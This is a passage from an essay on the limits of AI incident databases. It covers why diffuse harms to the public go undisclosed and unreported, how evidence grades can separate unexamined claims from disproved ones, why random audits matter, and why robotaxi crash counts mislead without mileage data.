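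Companies are less likely to have disclosed a risk when the harm is spread across many people. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had not disclosed the relevant type of risk in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. They suggest that harms to the public at large rarely give any one person a claim against the company. Without a claim, no court will order the company to hand over its records, so these harms are also harder to prove.

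Official reporting could repeat the pattern. Under Article 73, an infringement of fundamental rights counts as serious only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale, according to Taylor Wessing. This high threshold is meant to prevent too many reports. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected one applicant, her case would probably fall below the threshold, and she would have no way of knowing how many others the tool had rejected.

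A missing investigation isn't evidence against a claim, and grades can distinguish claims that nobody has investigated from claims that have been disproved. Suppose a database has 40 accusations against a tutoring app and 40 against lenders' scoring models, and ten in each group have a high grade. Investigators have shown that the other 30 claims about the app are false, while nobody has examined the other 30 about the lenders. An analyst who excluded everything below high would report ten for each. Reporting the app's other 30 as "contradicted" and the lenders' other 30 as "unassessable" would show readers that the lenders might have caused up to four times as much harm as the record proves.

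A large number of unassessable claims is also a reason to investigate, especially if the alleged harm is severe. A regulator or charity could choose some at random and pay someone to obtain the records. If investigators checked 40 claims from a group of 200 and confirmed 10, the best estimate would be that 25% of the whole group is true, with an interval from about 12% to 38%, or roughly 23 to 77 claims. Random selection matters because investigators would otherwise be likely to pick the claims with the best documents or the most persistent victims.

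Editors can also word a claim to match what the evidence can show. It may be impossible to show why a scoring model rejected a particular resident, but an auditor could submit applications that differ only in postcode. A finding that the model scores one postcode lower could earn a high grade without a named victim.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Separate labels stop analysts from treating neglected claims as false, but they don't provide lawyers or recover lost records, which people may need to prove their claims. A government that funded only projects with highly graded evidence would still neglect the same people.

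### What grades can't correct

Weighting entries by the strength of their evidence cannot account for harms that have no entry, and these can far outnumber the recorded ones. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries in the AIID for 2025 about scams that use deepfakes to sell fake investments. In the same year, the FBI received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI. Research based on older surveys suggests that only about 4.8% of the victims of mass-market fraud complain to the government or to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. If that share applied here, the complaints would represent about 92,000 victims.

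Uneven reporting can also reverse a ranking. If people report half of all robotaxi crashes but only one scam in 20, then 50 crashes and 20 scams in a database represent 100 crashes and 400 scams. Even if all 70 entries had a high grade, ranking the risks by number of entries would put them in the wrong order.

Incident counts can also mislead when exposure is unknown, even if the evidence for each incident is strong. Mengesha and colleagues took their figures on self-driving vehicles from US crash reports, which companies must file and which belong in the top evidence tier. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Grading the crash reports wouldn't have revealed this improvement, because that required mileage data.

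The mileage is an estimate. The team had to extend an industry association's figures using milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and guesses at Waymo's share of the total. Outsiders have even less data on how much most other AI systems are used, because companies seldom publish how many decisions a system makes or how many conversations it holds. To tell whether self-driving vehicles make the roads safer, analysts would need to know both a reliable crash rate and how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips.
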